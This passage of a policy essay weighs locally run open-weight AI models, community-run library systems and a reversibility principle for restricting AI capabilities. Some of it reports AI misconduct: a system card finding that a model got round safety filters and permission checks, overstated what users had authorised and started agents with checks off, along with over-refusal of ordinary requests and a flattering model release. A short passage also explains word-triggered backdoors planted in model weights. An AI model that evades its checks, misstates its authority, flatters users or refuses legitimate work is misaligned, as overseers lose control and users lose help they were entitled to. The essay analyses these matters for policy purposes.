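Most tenants can't afford these machines. Emarque's *RTX Spark Laptops*, a shop's listing in Malaysian ringgit, has a small desktop from MSI from RM20,999 and one from ASUS at RM24,699, or roughly $5,000 to $6,000 at about four ringgit to the dollar. That would pay for a $20 monthly subscription to a hosted assistant for more than 20 years, though the computer can also do other things. Epoch AI gave the price of the RTX 5090, the graphics card alone, as under $2,500 in August 2025.

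### How far local models are behind

Stanger calls a 120-billion-parameter model "an AI approaching frontier capability", where the *frontier* means the best closed models. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier suggest that this description overstates the model's capability.

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model. For every day from January to late May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and measured how much time had passed since the best model of any kind scored no higher, allowing for statistical uncertainty. The average lag was four months, up from three in an October 2025 estimate. Without the allowance for uncertainty, it was six months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

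Most other estimates of the lag are longer. In April, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, trailed by four to seven months in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer estimates of six to seven months in cybersecurity (October 2026) and about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture (September).

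Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests with private questions. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers often use open models through third-party services that may run them badly. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased, so outsiders can't see the whole frontier.

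Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can also make it look smaller than it is. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculated that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a closed model 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used for the comparison, while the best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

These figures don't cover what a tenant could run at home, because the leading open-weight models are too large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz (2026). At 4 bits each, they take up 1,400 GB, or the full memory of eleven 128 GB machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that fit on a single gaming card. The lag was shortest on a composite index (6.3 months) and longest in a ranking based on which answers people preferred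 (12.4 months). Epoch AI also warned that small models are more likely to be tuned to particular tests, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

Epoch AI's May 2026 data provides a rough update. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which is about the size in the example and has roughly 5 billion active parameters, scored 140.8. That is close to o3-mini, a closed model from January 2025, and far below the best closed model in the data, which scored 159.4. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with only 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 when it came out in February 2026. The best models had passed that score by April 2025, so a model that would fit on a gaming graphics card was at least ten months behind. The scores are uncertain by several points, and reducing a model's weights to 4 bits can make it slightly worse.

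In *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), Ahmad Osman, who promotes local AI, forecasts that a model running on one RTX 5090 graphics card will match GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months. Even if he is right, home users would be waiting a year and a half for a level of performance that the best closed models had already surpassed when he made the forecast.

### A test in public services

A tenant asking how to apply for public housing doesn't need the best AI model. Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, tested whether locally run models could answer such questions as well as a commercial system. The chatbot on Portugal's government portal, gov.pt, covers more than 2,300 public services and is supplied by a large technology company. The researchers, at the University of Lisbon, built an alternative on their own servers.

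Their system first searches the portal's pages for the passages most relevant to a question and gives the model up to three documents to answer from. With this technique, called *retrieval*, the model doesn't need to have memorised the rules. The researchers wrote 146 questions with known answers, then reworded each to be longer and chattier. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 5 for how closely it matched the known one.

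| System | Direct questions | Longer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Local model, 70 billion parameters, with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
| Commercial gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Local model, 70 billion parameters, without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Local model, 8 billion parameters, with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |
| Local model, 8 billion parameters, without retrieval | 2.56 | 2.48 |

The larger local model did about as well as the commercial chatbot, which is good evidence that a public agency can run a capable assistant itself when the answers are in a known set of documents. The two may not be as close as their ratings, though, because the ratings came from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had built their larger model from it, so it may have given higher ratings to wording like its own. The ratings also measured only how closely an answer resembled the known one, so an answer with one wrong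 deadline could still be rated highly.

When the larger local model failed completely, it was usually because it was too cautious. It wrongly rejected 6% of the proper questions as outside its subject. It also refused 98% of the 61 questions that a public chatbot should refuse, such as requests for a medical diagnosis, while the commercial chatbot refused all of them. A wrong refusal is annoying for a tenant but much easier to notice than an invented rule.

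The result doesn't apply to laptops. The 70-billion-parameter model needed about 48 GB of graphics memory even at 4 bits per parameter. To serve many people, the researchers used a machine with ten professional graphics cards. With 100 users at once, some waited about 30 seconds for 100 tokens, or a short paragraph. The 8-billion-parameter model was far faster and would run on many home computers, but its answers were much worse. The researchers did not test retrieval with models of 24 to 32 billion parameters, the sizes that best suit a gaming card.

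The test also shows why anyone who calls a system "sovereign" needs to say for whom. If Portugal adopted the local system, its government would no longer depend on a foreign company for the answers, but a citizen who used it would still be using a model hosted by someone else, in this case the state.

### What local running does not give

A user who runs a model on their own device can see the full instructions it receives and repeat a test as often as they like. They also hold the model's weights, but these are billions of numbers, and nobody can work out from reading them what the model will say about, for example, withheld rent. Developers who publish weights often keep the training data private, so the user may not know which laws or whose opinions the model learned from.

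Holding the weights also doesn't rule out planted faults. Someone who tampers with the training can make a model behave normally until a certain word or name appears. For example, if a model gives bad advice only when a question names a particular landlord, and one in a million test questions does so, a tester who tries 10,000 questions has about a 1% chance of finding the fault. Comparing the file's fingerprint with the published one only confirms that the user has the same model as everyone else, including any planted fault.

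People who run a model on their own device become responsible for its safety updates. A provider that finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model can fix it quickly for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version but can't replace the copies people already have, and someone running one at home may never hear about the fix. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews for cyber risk cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far. A local model can also go out of date. If a state changes its eviction notice period in January, a model trained the year before will keep giving the old one unless the user supplies the new law.

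Running a model locally doesn't directly help people detect errors either. A small model on a laptop invents quotations as fluently as a large one in a data centre, and probably more often. Users may also notice fewer errors if they trust the model more because it is private. Checking a large model's answers with a small one is less reliable than it seems, because developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones (*distillation*), so the small model may repeat the large one's mistakes.

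The one real benefit of a local model for detecting errors is that it stays the same until its owner changes it. A tenant who learns that his local model gets dates wrong can still rely on that knowledge next month. With a hosted model, an unannounced update could make that knowledge obsolete.

These limits make a local model more attractive as a reserve than as an everyday assistant. John Dickerson, who runs the software company Mozilla.ai, advises organisations to keep an open-weight model as a fallback, even if they normally use something else. In his company's interview *Sovereign AI*, he says that providers can and do turn off access, and that models change behind the scenes. Mozilla.ai benefits from this advice because it makes tools for switching between models, but the advice is still sound. One of its free tools, llamafile, packs a model and the software to run it into a single file.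 A tenant could keep such a file on his laptop and try it on an old question, so that he knows what it can do before an outage happens.

### Models run by a community

Most people will not buy a $5,000 computer or follow security announcements. Stanger proposes that local institutions do it for them, as a middle course between a few large companies and everyone alone with a laptop. Her design has four parts:

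- *Tiering.* Users prove who and where they are before they get dangerous capabilities, much as drivers need a licence, while everything else stays open to all.
- *Privacy.* Operators can prove what their machines are running but cannot read what people do on them.
- *Federation.* Local institutions run the systems and connect them through open protocols, so that no company controls the whole.
- *Portability.* People can take their history with an assistant to another provider, as they can with a phone number.

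She considers portability the most important, because being able to leave gives a person a right and not just a well-run service. She overstates the problem when she says users cannot take their context to a rival, since they can already download conversations and paste a summary into another assistant. But she is right that they lose much of what the first assistant had built up.

The idea for the local systems in her proposal comes from Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Emmer de Albuquerque Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. They call such a system a *Kami*, which is short for Knowledge Artefact Management Intelligence and is the Japanese word for a spirit that belongs to one place. A Kami serves a defined community, is accountable to it and has fixed limits on its computing power and reach. It shuts down on a set date unless the community renews it.

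Stanger's example is a county historical society whose Kami answers questions from a century of deeds, newspapers and recorded memories. A resident looking for her grandmother's farm uses it at the library, and each answer cites the box and folder that hold the source. When she finds a misdated photograph, her correction goes into the archive. The charter lasts three years, and if the board doesn't renew it, the Kami is retired but the archive remains.

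Errors are easier to detect here than with most commercial assistants, because the original document is in the same building and someone there can explain it. To understand who controls the system, the resident can find out who sits on the board. Stanger wants public libraries to host many of these systems. The United States has about 9,000 public libraries, with 17,000 outlets, and they already share catalogues and lend to one another without a company in charge. She wants universities to advise but not govern, because leading universities increasingly depend on AI companies for computing power and money.

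Stanger estimates that a first federation of 100 to 150 institutions would cost about $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and the full system $50 billion to $75 billion over five. Both estimates come from her own analysis, in a companion essay that she provides on request. The first federation would cost about $10 million per institution, well over a thousand times the price of an RTX Spark desktop, so most of the money would presumably pay for staff, development and larger servers. Stanger says the full system's yearly cost would be about 2% of the industry's current annual spending on infrastructure. That comparison makes the system look affordable, but it doesn't show that a library's users would benefit enough to justify spending $10 million.

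### Capability, upkeep and capture

Stanger says none of this is hypothetical, but her evidence is about public deliberation rather than locally run AI. In 2024 Taiwan's digital ministry brought together 447 citizens online to discuss fraudulent deepfake advertisements. Support for forcing platforms to disclose their algorithms fell by 27.5 points after participants weighed the trade-offs, while nearly nine in ten backed labels on AI-generated content. The government changed the law within months. In Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents proposed and voted on ideas for the area's future. These cases suggest that a community could write sensible rules for a Kami, but they don't show that it could keep one running.

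How capable a Kami would be depends on the job. The Portuguese test suggests that a local system can do well if its documents contain the answers and its server can run a fairly large model. That would cover looking up a farm in an archive, but not helping a tenant decide whether to settle an eviction case, which requires applying the law to facts that no archive contains. A library's Kami might help the tenant more by finding the official text of the statute and the legal aid office's phone number than by advising him.

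Upkeep is the objection most likely to sink the smaller institutions. Someone has to install security fixes, test new models, add changed laws and answer complaints, and a county historical society may have one part-time employee. Kakkad and colleagues give an invented example of the economics. A central service costs $6,000 a month plus $0.0004 per request, and a distributed one costs $1,500 plus $0.0012. The distributed one saves $4,500 in fixed costs but loses $0.0008 on every request, so it is cheaper up to

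$4,500 ÷ $0.0008 = 5.625 million requests a month.

A town library would stay far below that number. But Kakkad and colleagues add that with so few requests, a cloud service that charges only for use may be cheaper than either. Libraries could share servers and technicians to spread the cost, though the more they share, the more they give up the local control that was the reason for the project. A neglected Kami will at least shut down at its end date instead of giving outdated answers for years.

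Stanger's worry about universities also applies to libraries. A library can't train a large model itself, so it will depend on a company that publishes weights, and perhaps on a donor that paid for the computers. Training on decentralised computers might one day offer a way around this. Dickerson mentions a 72-billion-parameter model that the company Covenant trained this way in March 2026, but he says it isn't state of the art. Published weights limit the developer's hold over the library, because the developer can stop releasing new versions but can't withdraw the old ones. The library would still be vulnerable if a donor paid its running costs, because the donor could stop.

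A local board can be captured too. If the county's largest landlord sits on it, the Kami may say little about withholding rent. Local control can also make privacy more important, because a tenant may mind a neighbour on the library staff reading his questions more than a stranger at OpenAI reading them. Attestation could prevent that, but only if the library has the equipment and someone outside the library checks the software.

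Residents can attend the board's meetings and complain to the officials who fund it, so they have more say than ChatGPT's subscribers do. But the board can let the Kami expire during someone's appeal. A charter could require several months' notice and an export of each user's files, and a neighbouring library could agree to take over the files.

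## Restrictions that depend on whether a failure can be reversed

A tenant who runs an open-weight model on his own laptop can ask it for anything, and no provider can intervene. That freedom is useful when he wants a letter about his heating, but people could die if he wanted help growing a pathogen and the model could provide it. It would be absurd to apply a rule strict enough for the pathogen request to the letter.

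One principle for telling such cases apart is that people should be free to use AI as they like where they can notice a failure and undo it. Under it, restrictions should become stricter as failures get harder to undo and as more of the harm falls on other people. The principle complements cognitive sovereignty, because being able to detect errors and leave protects users mainly against failures they can still put right. If an assistant deletes a tenant's only photographs of his broken boiler, he can switch to another assistant, but that won't recover the photographs.

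### Four questions about a failure

An *irreversible failure* is one whose harm nobody can undo at acceptable cost once someone notices it. Four questions help to place a failure on the scale:

1. Does anyone notice it in time?
2. Can anyone undo it?
3. What does undoing it cost?
4. Who pays, the person who took the risk or someone else?

| Failure | Noticed in time? | Can anyone undo it? | At what cost? | Who pays? |
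|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bad essay | Usually, on rereading | Yes | An hour or two | The writer |
| Deleted files | Often within days | Yes, with a backup | A few minutes, or all of the work if there is no backup | The owner and anyone who shared the files |
| A bank transfer to the wrong person | Often within hours or days | Sometimes, if the bank acts before the recipient spends the money | Up to the whole sum | The payer, or sometimes the bank |
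| A wrong medicine dose | Sometimes too late | It depends on the drug and the delay | Treatment, lasting injury or death | The patient |
| Help with a pathogen | Perhaps only once people fall ill | No, once the disease is spreading | Possibly many lives | Mostly people who never used the AI |

The risk of a bad essay doesn't justify any restriction. The best safeguard against mistakenly deleting files is a backup, which makes the deletion reversible without limiting what anyone may do. A bank can similarly make the first payment to a new recipient reversible by holding it for a few hours.

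The medicine dose is a harder case because refusing to answer can also cause irreversible harm. A parent who asks at two in the morning how much fever medicine a child can take needs an answer. An assistant could show the dose from the official leaflet next to its own and give the number of a poison helpline. Identity checks or outright refusal are easiest to justify for help with a pathogen, which does badly on all four questions.

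Whether a failure can be reversed depends on the circumstances as well as on the kind of task. Samuel Robinson could easily have corrected his false quotation before the court read it, but could hardly have corrected it afterwards. A tenant who wins compensation for a wrongful eviction may still not get his home back, because someone else may be living in it.

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) classes financial and organisational damage as often reversible, through compensation, restructuring or legal remedies, but some injuries and all deaths as irreversible. Privacy falls in between, because a company may quickly patch the software that leaked people's data, but the loss of privacy can last. The classification treats compensation as a kind of reversal, which is only partly right. If a bank refunds a customer who paid a fraudster, the customer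 recovers the money but the bank bears the loss.

### What waiting is worth

People have a reason to delay an irreversible decision if they can learn something in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher (*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, 1974) and the economist Claude Henry (1974) developed this idea as *quasi-option value*, the value of the information someone gains by delaying the decision.

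OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting with the example of a forest whose owner could clear it for farming. The owner knows what the crops would earn but not what the forest's species are worth. He can't get the forest back once he clears it, but if he waits, he may find out that it contains something valuable, and he can still clear it if it doesn't. Waiting is worth more than a simple comparison of averages suggests if the outcome is uncertain, the decision can't be reversed and there is something to learn by waiting.

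The same reasoning applies to a new AI capability, here with invented numbers. With a probability of 0.9, the capability is harmless and brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods. With a probability of 0.1, it is harmful and causes a loss of 60 in each period. Everyone learns the truth after the first period. Before then, allowing the capability for one period is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3.

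Once the truth is known, a regulator who can still choose will allow the capability only if it is harmless, so the second period has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

| Decision | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow it, and withdraw it if it proves harmful | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Allow it, with no way to withdraw it | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Wait, and learn the truth | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 3 | 3 |
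| Forbid it permanently | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the same odds, allowing the capability is better than waiting if someone can withdraw it (12 against 9) and worse if nobody can (6 against 9). When nobody can withdraw it, waiting is worth 3 more than the best decision that commits the regulator now, and this difference is the quasi-option value. If nobody would learn anything by waiting, or if the restriction could never be lifted, even allowing the capability permanently is better.

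Whether a capability can be withdrawn affects the right choice only when the probability of harm, *p*, is between about 8% and 14%. Waiting is better than permanent permission when 120*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 8%. It is better than permission that someone can withdraw when 60*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 14%.

The size of the loss can matter more still. If it were 20 instead of 60, allowing the capability would be best in both cases. If it were 300, waiting would be best in both. The OECD reports a similar finding from a study of forests in Costa Rica, where quasi-option value favoured more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary factors such as the forest's value to the rest of the world.

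*Metis AI* (2026), a paper on digital tasks that resist automation, gives the extreme example of an irreversible step in which one keystroke executes a $500 million trade. It argues that AI systems tend to take such steps too early, because they optimise for a defined goal that leaves out the value of keeping other choices open. The paper also cites the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought people should give extra weight to catastrophic outcomes when they are irreversible. That advice is hard to apply when either allowing or restricting a capability could lead to a catastrophe, as when the capability might help either to cause an epidemic or to stop one.

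### Whether people learn by waiting or by using

Waiting is worth 9 only if people can discover the truth without using the capability. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and they conclude that it should adopt a technology like generative AI gradually. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that some harms may appear only when people use AI in the real world. In that case, people learn nothing about those harms by waiting, and rapid adoption reveals them sooner. His case for rapid adoption is stronger when people can reverse it.

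The right assumption depends on the harm. Before a model's release, a laboratory can test whether it gives useful instructions for a known weapon. But no laboratory test can show how five years of using AI assistants affects tenants' ability to read a statute.

A small trial is a possible compromise. In the example above, suppose that a trial with a tenth of users is enough to reveal the truth, and that nobody can take the capability away from those users afterwards. The trial is worth 0.3 in the first period. In the second it is worth 8.4, which is 9 minus an expected loss of 0.6 from the users who may be left with a harmful capability. The total is 8.7, nearly as much as learning the truth without anyone using the capability.

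Gans makes a less favourable assumption, that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of people who use the AI. A trial with a tenth of users would then usually miss the harm and be worth about 3.8, less than the 6 from releasing the capability to everyone. The best share in this example would be three-quarters of users, worth only about 6.4. Small trials are therefore most useful for harms that show up quickly in a few cases, such as software that deletes files. They are much less useful for rare misuse, because a careful attacker may not be among the first thousand users.

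In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine learning by use with learning by waiting. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down, and it may care less than society does about the harm. They recommend an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the company may go in each period, which the regulator raises or holds as evidence comes in. They prove that this limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how much it cares about the harm. If the number of possible scales is finite, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

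A company that goes more slowly than the limit does no harm in this model, because it slows down only when it values the chance to stop if bad news arrives. Slowing down can also give people time to prepare, for example by developing vaccines or passing laws. But a speed limit needs someone who can enforce it, such as a provider that caps the number of people who use a hosted model. Nobody can cap the use of weights that are already public.

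### Risks people take for themselves

If the harm falls only on the person who takes the risk, irreversibility is a weaker reason to restrict them. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gives the example of someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the official should warn him and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

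Drowning is irreversible, so Mill evidently didn't think irreversibility alone justified overruling an informed adult. An assistant that follows his reasoning would answer an adult's questions about climbing alone or fasting for a week, and would state the dangers clearly. It would intervene only when the user doesn't know what is about to happen. For example, a tenant who has misread a notice may ask an AI agent to tell his landlord he will move out by Friday. The agent could hold the message and point out that the notice gives him until the end of the month. He could then still choose to send it.

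Mill's other case is a person who sells himself into slavery. Mill says the law is right not to enforce the contract, because the seller gives up all future use of his freedom, and freedom does not include being "free not to be free". Someone who changes his mind halfway across the bridge can turn round, but a slave who changes his mind needs another person's permission to go free.

Some agreements about AI are also irrevocable, though few come close to slavery. A tenant might sign over the management of his money and correspondence to an AI service on terms that he can never cancel. Following Mill, a court could refuse to enforce those terms but leave him free to delegate as much as he liked for as long as he liked. Letting a skill fade is different, because nobody else holds him to it and he can usually practise again. Mill thought his reasons applied well beyond slavery, though he accepted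 that ordinary life constantly requires people to limit their own freedom.

When other people could be hurt, Mill allowed some precautions in advance. His example was poison, which is useful but can also be used for murder. He supported warning labels, since no buyer could want not to know what he was buying. He opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poison expensive for everyone and unobtainable for some. He preferred a register in which the seller records the buyer's name and address, the time, the quantity and the stated purpose.

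Mill's register resembles *tiered access*, which leaves ordinary capabilities open but requires identity checks or approval for dangerous ones. The register lets almost anyone buy poison but makes it hard to misuse it without getting caught. This works when a single death leads to an investigation and the threat of punishment deters most buyers from misuse. It is not enough for a pathogen, because catching the culprit doesn't stop an epidemic. For pathogen-related capabilities, a provider has to decide who gets access beforehand, which is closer to the certificate Mill rejected.

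### Restrictions in practice

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files and sending messages, can ask for permission only when an action would be hard to reverse. An agent can rewrite a draft without asking, but stop for permission before it sends a payment or erases a disk. It should ask rarely, or the user will get into the habit of approving everything. Software can often remove the need to ask by making the action reversible, for example by moving deleted files to a folder that it empties after 30 days.

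Permission checks also fail if the agent gets around them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with the checks turned off. Anthropic says that these cases made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored and were aimed at finishing the user's task. That could still mean almost 100 cases per million outputs, so it is safer to have a backup that the agent cannot delete.

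Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September 2026, are another example of tiered access. They have identical weights but different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

Fable's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A *probe* examines the model's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything that looks related to hacking. A separate model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests. Fable 5.1 will look for security flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, because attackers more often work with those.

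OpenAI has taken a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get its most advanced cyber features.

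OpenAI released the rest of Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme got access first, with paying customers and software developers to follow "in the coming days". A few days may be enough time to discover that a safeguard doesn't work, but it is too short to reveal a harm that develops slowly.

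Both companies' practice resembles the principle but doesn't quite follow it. Anthropic divides cyber risk into two tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack methods but still needs people for large operations, while a Tier 2 model can conduct whole operations by itself and develop new methods. These tiers measure what a model can do, not whether anyone can repair the damage. A hospital with good backups can restore files locked in an attack, but it can't make stolen patient records secret again. A system based on reversibility would treat the theft as more serious, even if it took less skill.

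Restrictions also do harm, often to people who pose no threat. If 100 of a million cyber requests come from attackers, a filter that blocks 95% of the attackers' requests and 1% of the others will block 95 dangerous requests and 9,999 harmless ones (these figures are invented). That could still be worthwhile if the mistakes are easy to undo. A programmer who gets a weaker model's answer loses some time and can apply for access, while the victim of an attack may have no remedy.

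Harmless users can't always get around the filter, though. *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (Axios, 2026) reports that many people who defend computer systems found that the leading models refused a lot of their requests. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol for defenders it had vetted. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5 did at launch, but it has deliberately kept a wide safety margin.

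Vetting also leaves some defenders out. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) notes that at launch Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain organisations in the United States, although attackers can strike a hospital in any country. As an alternative, Anthropic offers Claude Security, which restricts the task instead of the person. Any customer on its Enterprise plan can use the product, which runs on Mythos 5.1 but only scans the customer's code and suggests repairs for a human to review.

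### Published weights and concentrated control

Publishing a model's weights is one of the least reversible things a developer can do, because nobody can recall the copies people have downloaded. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights, so publishing the restricted model's weights would also publish the less restricted model. Anyone with a copy could run it without the probe and the second model that block requests.

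The best argument for withholding dangerous weights is that a company can still publish them next year, but can't withdraw them once they are published. The people who would suffer from an epidemic never agreed to the risk, and they gain little from a stranger's freedom to run the model at home. In the two-period example, publication corresponds to permanent permission, which is worth 6, while withholding is worth 9 if people use the time to learn.

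The best argument for publishing a model's weights is that withholding them can have irreversible effects too. While a few companies control the best models, businesses build on them, offices stop training people to work without them, and the model companies gain money and political influence that help them keep their position. They may promise to publish later, but by then nobody may be able to make them. Published weights give users a copy that no company or government can withdraw. Researchers can also examine the model without asking permission, and defenders who would never pass an American company's vetting can use it.

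Stanger makes part of this case when she warns that "architecture long outlives intentions". She points out that in April 2026, Anthropic chose to offer its most capable model to about 50 vetted partners instead of releasing it. She accepts that this may have been the responsible choice, but objects that one private company made it alone, without public deliberation or any structure that could hold it to account.

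The OECD describes a similar conflict in climate policy. If governments wait for better evidence before they act, they avoid spending money they can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be irreversible. Subtracting the lasting harm of delay from the value of withholding gives a rough test for the AI example. Withholding is worth 9 and publishing 6, so publishing is better if the delay causes lasting harm of more than 3 through concentrated control.

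Nobody has measured the two harms on a common scale, but the gap between open and closed models offers some guidance. Most estimates put the best open-weight models four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A company that withholds its weights therefore delays the spread of a capability by some months, unless other developers also hold back. Those months help with cybersecurity, because defenders can use them to find and fix flaws. They help less with pathogens, because vaccines and hospital capacity take longer to prepare. The short gap also weakens the argument about concentrated control, because a company with a lead of only months has less power over people willing to use a slightly older model.

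The case for withholding a model is therefore strongest when it could materially help someone kill large numbers of people, and it requires developers to agree on where to stop. Stanger, who wants to take control away from a few companies, also says that no one can responsibly give an unverified stranger help with making a pathogen. That objection doesn't extend to a model that is only better at writing legal arguments. A false quotation from such a model would do no more damage than one from a hosted model, and its users would gain an assistant that nobody could take away.

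### When reversibility becomes clear only afterwards

People often discover that a failure was irreversible only when they try to reverse it. A company may believe it has backups until it needs one and finds the files damaged. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed, regardless of how much people use the technology. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o within about a day, but it couldn't undo what users had done in the meantime.

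This objection rules out a simple division into reversible and irreversible failures. It doesn't defeat the principle, because a regulator can work with a probability. In the two-period example, let *q* be the chance that someone can withdraw the capability if it proves harmful. Allowing it is then worth

12*q* + 6(1 − *q*) = 6 + 6*q*,

which is more than the 9 from waiting if *q* is above one half. The regulator has to judge whether withdrawal is more likely to work than not, which is easier than being certain.

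Companies can make that judgement less of a guess by testing it. An office can practise restoring its files from a backup before it loses any, and a provider can switch off a new feature for an hour to see which customers' systems stop working. Tests like these work for software and money, but they can't show whether a person would recover from bad advice or whether a published model would help terrorists, so *q* will stay uncertain for those harms. The company that wants to release the product shouldn't be the only one to estimate *q*.

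### Small steps that add up

A series of steps may be irreversible even if each one could be reversed when it was taken. A housing office that hands its letters to an AI can take the work back next month, because its clerks still know how to do it. The same is true when it hands over appointments, and then first decisions on applications. But after ten years the clerks who knew the work have left, and the office can no longer take it back.

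Whether an office can reverse its decision to delegate work also depends on what other organisations do. If its system fails, it can borrow experienced clerks from its neighbours, but not once all of them have delegated the same work. An office that checks only its own ability to go back will therefore overestimate how reversible its decision is.

*Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, as people use AI more, their ability to deal with unfamiliar problems declines gradually until it reaches a threshold and collapses. Each user counts the immediate benefit in full but gives less weight than society does to keeping that ability, so people adopt more AI than is best for society. Moderate use can still be good for everyone, because some of the effort that AI saves was redundant.

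The threshold comes from the model's assumptions, and real skills may decline more smoothly. But if the model is even roughly right, judging each use separately will allow every step toward the collapse. The remedy is to limit total use as well. A court system could let every clerk use AI freely but require each office to handle 5% of its cases by hand, with staff who could take over the rest. This restricts the institutions that create the shared risk, while a tenant can still delegate all of his own letters.

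### The power to classify risks

Someone has to decide which failures count as irreversible, and whoever does gains power over everyone else. Mill thought governments abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because they can describe almost any freedom as making some crime easier. That argument is especially easy to make about AI, since the same abilities can help or harm. Knowledge of chemistry helps poisoners as well as pharmacists, and a model that can write a persuasive letter for a tenant can also write one for a fraudster.

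A company's categories can also serve its own interests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Fable 5 came out in June, it passed requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Distillation means training another model on Fable's outputs. Someone might use it to copy a dangerous ability without the safeguards, which would be hard to reverse, but it also lets competitors copy an expensive product. Anthropic therefore has both a safety reason and a commercial reason to block it, and a user can't tell which mattered more.

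Governments can misuse the same power, and secrecy makes that harder to detect. Stanger describes an executive order of 2 June 2026 under which AI companies may voluntarily give the US government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency selects using classified tests. In August, officials showed the detailed rules to a handful of companies and did not plan to publish them. The order that suspended Fable 5 in June also lacked a detailed explanation.

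An industry body might not be much better. In July, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body to test new models, based on the organisation through which Wall Street regulates itself. Stanger prefers this to improvised government action, but she doubts that companies can create their own overseer. She cites the precedent of Facebook's Oversight Board, which received more than $200 million and reviewed the company's content decisions. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board.

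### Published criteria, appeals and expiry dates

Published criteria would make it harder to stretch a category. Because Anthropic describes its two cyber tiers, outsiders can argue that it has put a model in the wrong one, which they can't do with a classified test. A company has good reason to keep secret how its filters work, since attackers could use the details to get past them. It can still publish which kinds of request it blocks, why it considers the harm irreversible and how often it blocks harmless users by mistake.

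Appeals would help people the criteria treat wrongly, such as a security researcher whose ordinary work looks like an attack. Tran requires any working system of correction to send appeals to someone who can change the decision and who must give reasons. Tran adds that a provider should not be the only judge of whether its scrutiny is worth the burden. Appeals also give a company evidence it might otherwise never see. If it counts only the attacks it has stopped, its filter will look successful no matter how much legitimate work it blocks.

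A hospital under cyberattack can't wait a month for an appeal. In emergencies, a provider could grant temporary access at once, record what the user does and review the case afterwards, much as Mill's poison seller would have done. That would be reasonable for tools that repair a network but reckless for instructions on growing a pathogen, because the review would come too late.

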